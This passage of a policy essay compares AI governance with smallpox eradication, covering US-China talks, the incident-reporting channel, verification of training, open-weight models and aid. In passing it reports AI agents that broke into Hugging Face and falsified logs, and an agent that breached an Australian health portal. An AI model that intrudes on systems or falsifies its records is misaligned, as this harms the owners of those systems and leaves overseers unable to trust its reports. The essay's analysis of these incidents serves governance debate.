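The scale of AI investment makes it hard to pay developers to hold back. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London research institute Chatham House, cites a forecast that China would invest US$98 billion in AI in 2025. Foreign donors and international bodies spent US$98 million on smallpox eradication over 13 years, one-thousandth as much before adjusting for inflation. The governments rich enough to pay a leading developer to stop also want it to continue.

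Barrett's table in *Why Cooperate?* supports the same conclusion. It lists weakest-link goods as sometimes needing financing and mutual restraint as not needing it. Mutual restraint is instead hard to enforce.

Competing companies and governments would still lose from a serious AI accident, so their interests partly overlap. A company can want to beat its rivals and also want its own AI agents to stay inside their test environment. This makes agreements on accidents easier to reach than agreements on how capable AI should become.

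### The riskiest developers may be the strongest

Smallpox persisted mainly where governments had little money and few trained staff, whereas building the most advanced AI requires plenty of both. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues observe in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) that, at least until the end of 2024, only a few countries and large technology companies could afford to develop the models that others build on. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from one of the best-funded developers in the world.

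According to Wilkinson and colleagues, many poorer countries want access to chips, data and computing power more than they want rules, and depend on the United States or China for the technology. Few could build an AI system that endangers the world. Poorer countries lack means, as the countries where smallpox was endemic in 1967 did, but they mainly lack the ability to use AI or to defend themselves against it.

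One developer could undo the restraint of all the others by publishing an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Suppose open-weight models gain each new ability a year after the leading companies' private models. Safeguards on the private models would then give everyone else a year to prepare for a dangerous ability. After that, people could get the ability from an open-weight model, whose safeguards they can remove, and nobody could recall the copies.

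A year's delay is still useful. Hospitals and power companies could use it to fix weaknesses that the private models had helped them find. If the delay were only three months, many of them would still be at risk when the open-weight model came out.

China has a political reason to encourage the publication of AI models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their capabilities, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He later proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, as an alternative to expensive Western systems. Freely available AI can do a great deal of good in these countries, and a government trying to keep a dangerous ability from spreading would have to persuade them to give up some of that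 benefit.

### Hidden training and visible incidents

Health workers could see a smallpox rash and check whether anyone nearby was infected. Training an AI model produces no such visible sign, and a government cannot see what a rival's computers are doing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that countries could sign a safety agreement and secretly continue development through classified programmes or private companies, much as the Soviet Union did with its smallpox weapon.

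Military AI is a recent test of this problem. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major military actions.

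Such an agreement can have some value without inspectors, because both governments have reason to fear a war started by a faulty program. But a commander under pressure could approve a machine's recommendation without examining it, and outsiders could not tell this from a human decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in this way.

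Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept checks on AI training that give outsiders access to its models and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. WHO's smallpox commissions did not face this obstacle, because a country lost nothing when inspectors confirmed that it was free of the disease.

Training can be partly observed because it needs large numbers of advanced chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to these chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. The controls depend on the government being able to track chips, which might also help with verification. But they exist to keep the United States ahead, and they are a poor basis for an agreement with China. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend investing more in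 hardware and monitoring tools that would make limits enforceable.

Incidents are easier to detect than training, especially when they damage somebody else's computers. But the smallpox virus could not alter a health ministry's case reports, whereas the agents at Hugging Face falsified logs, so even an honest developer's records may be wrong.

### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments later set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

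The channel could prevent an accident from becoming a conflict. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would assure the other that AI agents in its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. A government could use the channel to report its own accident early, which is easier to believe than an explanation given after the other side discovers it.

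A telephone line between the two governments is useful only if they know what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, suggested the governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

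Before the November round, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 raised similar questions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, citing people involved in China's negotiations. It asked which events a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not. It also argued that nobody can learn how AI risks develop without a record of cases. WHO's smallpox staff built such a record, starting from reports that covered perhaps 1% of cases. Early AI reports would probably be just as incomplete, but governments have less reason to improve them. A health ministry that found more smallpox could get more vaccine, whereas an AI company that reports an incident may help its competitors or attract a regulator.

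Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits. Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If both are right, the gap is small enough that China keeps competing but large enough that Trump can approve talks, and this could change if the gap widens or narrows.

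### Rival sponsors and a neutral body

The United States and China, the two AI powers, are competing for influence in poorer countries, as the sponsors of smallpox eradication did. Kerry and colleagues note that each proposed a United Nations resolution on AI and supported the other's, and that both see poorer countries as a geopolitical opportunity. China now offers these countries open-source models and training.

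But the rivals are mostly sponsoring access to AI, not its safety. Each also wants other countries to rely on its technology rather than its rival's. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. In the smallpox campaign, by contrast, a country could use both Soviet and American vaccine without harming either donor.

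Safety testing would be easier to sponsor jointly. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Each could then run similar tests at home without showing the other its models. In 1967 WHO's reference laboratories went further and tested the vaccine itself. If the countries share only methods, each has to trust the other's results, and sharing a test for dangerous abilities may also show a rival which abilities to look for.

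Technical staff could work out these details more easily than presidents could, as Soviet and American health officials did in the 1960s. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend networks between experts and diplomatic back-channels that would still work in a crisis. But Manela attributes the smallpox officials' freedom to the neglect of their subject, and AI is hardly neglected. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier led the first round of the dialogue, and preparations for the next are part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Experts may find it harder to protect their work from a dispute over chips or tariffs.

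People also disagree about who should coordinate. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a system centred on the United Nations, with a guiding role for the UN's scientific panel on AI. Kerry and colleagues prefer a network of separate bodies, since no single organisation is likely to keep up with the technology. One example is the network of government AI safety institutes that grew out of Britain's conference at Bletchley Park. These institutes could share tests and train staff without waiting for every country to agree.

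Kerry and colleagues point to the internet, which loosely connected organisations run without a central governing body. The comparison helps with technical standards, because a computer that does not follow them cannot communicate with the rest. But a developer can ignore a safety standard and still sell its product. Neither a network of organisations nor a United Nations panel can make it comply, though either could help governments compare evidence.

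Smaller countries may provide some neutral ground. After meeting in Beijing in November, the Chinese premier and the Australian prime minister agreed to set up a dialogue on AI safety and governance, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. Australia has also signed the American declaration on supply chains and suffered a breach by an AI agent, so it has reasons to talk to both China and the United States.

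### Whether cooperation needs a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may be possible only after an AI disaster makes inaction unacceptable. They compare this with the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, which led to international safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new rules for banks. A crisis speeds up decisions and weakens the people who were blocking them. It usually produces new rules, but their quality depends on what governments prepared beforehand.

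In the example of two racing states, a disaster could raise each state's estimate of the risk from 2% to 4%. Each would then want to hold back if the other did. Each state would still need evidence about what the other was doing, which is why Wilkinson and colleagues want treaty drafts, monitoring tools and shutdown procedures prepared in advance. They also want safety institutes to have formal powers in a crisis, beyond giving advice.

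The events of 2026 fit this argument only loosely. The two governments agreed on an incident channel about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but they were already negotiating about trade, so the attack may not have caused the agreement. Neither government accepted limits on what its developers could build.

Disasters can also produce no agreement, or only part of one. The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk in 1979 did not lead to inspections, and COVID-19 led to a Pandemic Agreement that governments still cannot sign. Looking only at the origins of successful rules leaves out the crises that changed little, so the examples of Chernobyl and the banks probably make crises look more useful than they are. An AI disaster might also convince each side that the other had attacked it.

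Countries cooperated against smallpox without a new disaster to prompt them. Poorer countries voted the money through in 1966 after years of persuasion, when the disease was already killing people on a large scale. Those deaths helped prompt cooperation, as Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to do. AI is causing no comparable harm that most governments can see, and they may not get a second chance after a severe accident.

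### Whether enforcement is unavoidable

If the leading states and companies gain by racing, supporters of binding rules can argue that persuasion and aid will not be enough. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity staying in control of systems a thousand times more capable than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, replied that lawmakers should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

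Such laws would be national, so they would not require a world government. They could cover much of the problem, since a few countries host most of the leading developers. But an American ban would not bind Chinese companies, and the fear of losing to them is the main argument against such a ban. On the numbers above, a state that thinks the risk is 2% would rather race than hold back alone.

Voluntary promises are easier to obtain but also easier to abandon. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord covering internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, but an auditor could still discover careless practices, and a company's customers or insurers might act on a bad report.

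Legal rules can also disappear when governments change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a 2023 American order that made developers of powerful AI share safety information with the government. It lapsed after the next president took office. Rival states would discount any American promise that a later administration could withdraw, even if inspectors could verify compliance perfectly.

Bostrom argues for a global enforcer for technologies that could devastate civilization, and the case is strongest if a secret lead could be decisive. AI Impacts called a world government a "silver bullet" but doubted that one could emerge in time. It saw more hope in a treaty among the few states able to build superintelligence, together with a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons. The nuclear taboo formed partly because governments understood what nuclear war would do. They have no comparable agreement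 about what AI would do, and Kerry and colleagues quote an expert panel's finding that "developers still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate".

### What smallpox-style assistance could do

That lack of understanding is also a reason not to expect too much from aid. WHO's advisers brought a vaccine that had already ended smallpox in rich countries, but no method has been shown to keep every capable AI system under control. For now, donors would mostly be paying for tests, trained people and better defences.

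A fund could help countries that want to protect themselves from AI risks but lack the means. It could pay for staff to test AI systems before hospitals or ministries buy them, and for systems to report incidents. It could also pay to repair weaknesses in public computer networks, such as the health portal that an agent breached in Australia, and help countries that host data centres check who rents computing power. Each of these measures would benefit the recipients even if no other country joined.

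Assistance could also make careful development cheaper. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes a joint safety project with access to leading models and unusually large amounts of computing power. Members would publish its safety findings and share the rights to any commercial inventions, or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to take part. Small developers could then use safety methods they could not afford to discover themselves. Governments would still have to decide which findings were safe to publish, since some would also make AI more capable.

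A developer that believes it can win the race is a different case, because it already has money and experts and gives them up only if it expects to lose by continuing. Aid could not reveal whether the developer was training a model in secret. It also could not recover an open-weight model after publication, but it could help the hospitals and ministries that the model's users might attack.
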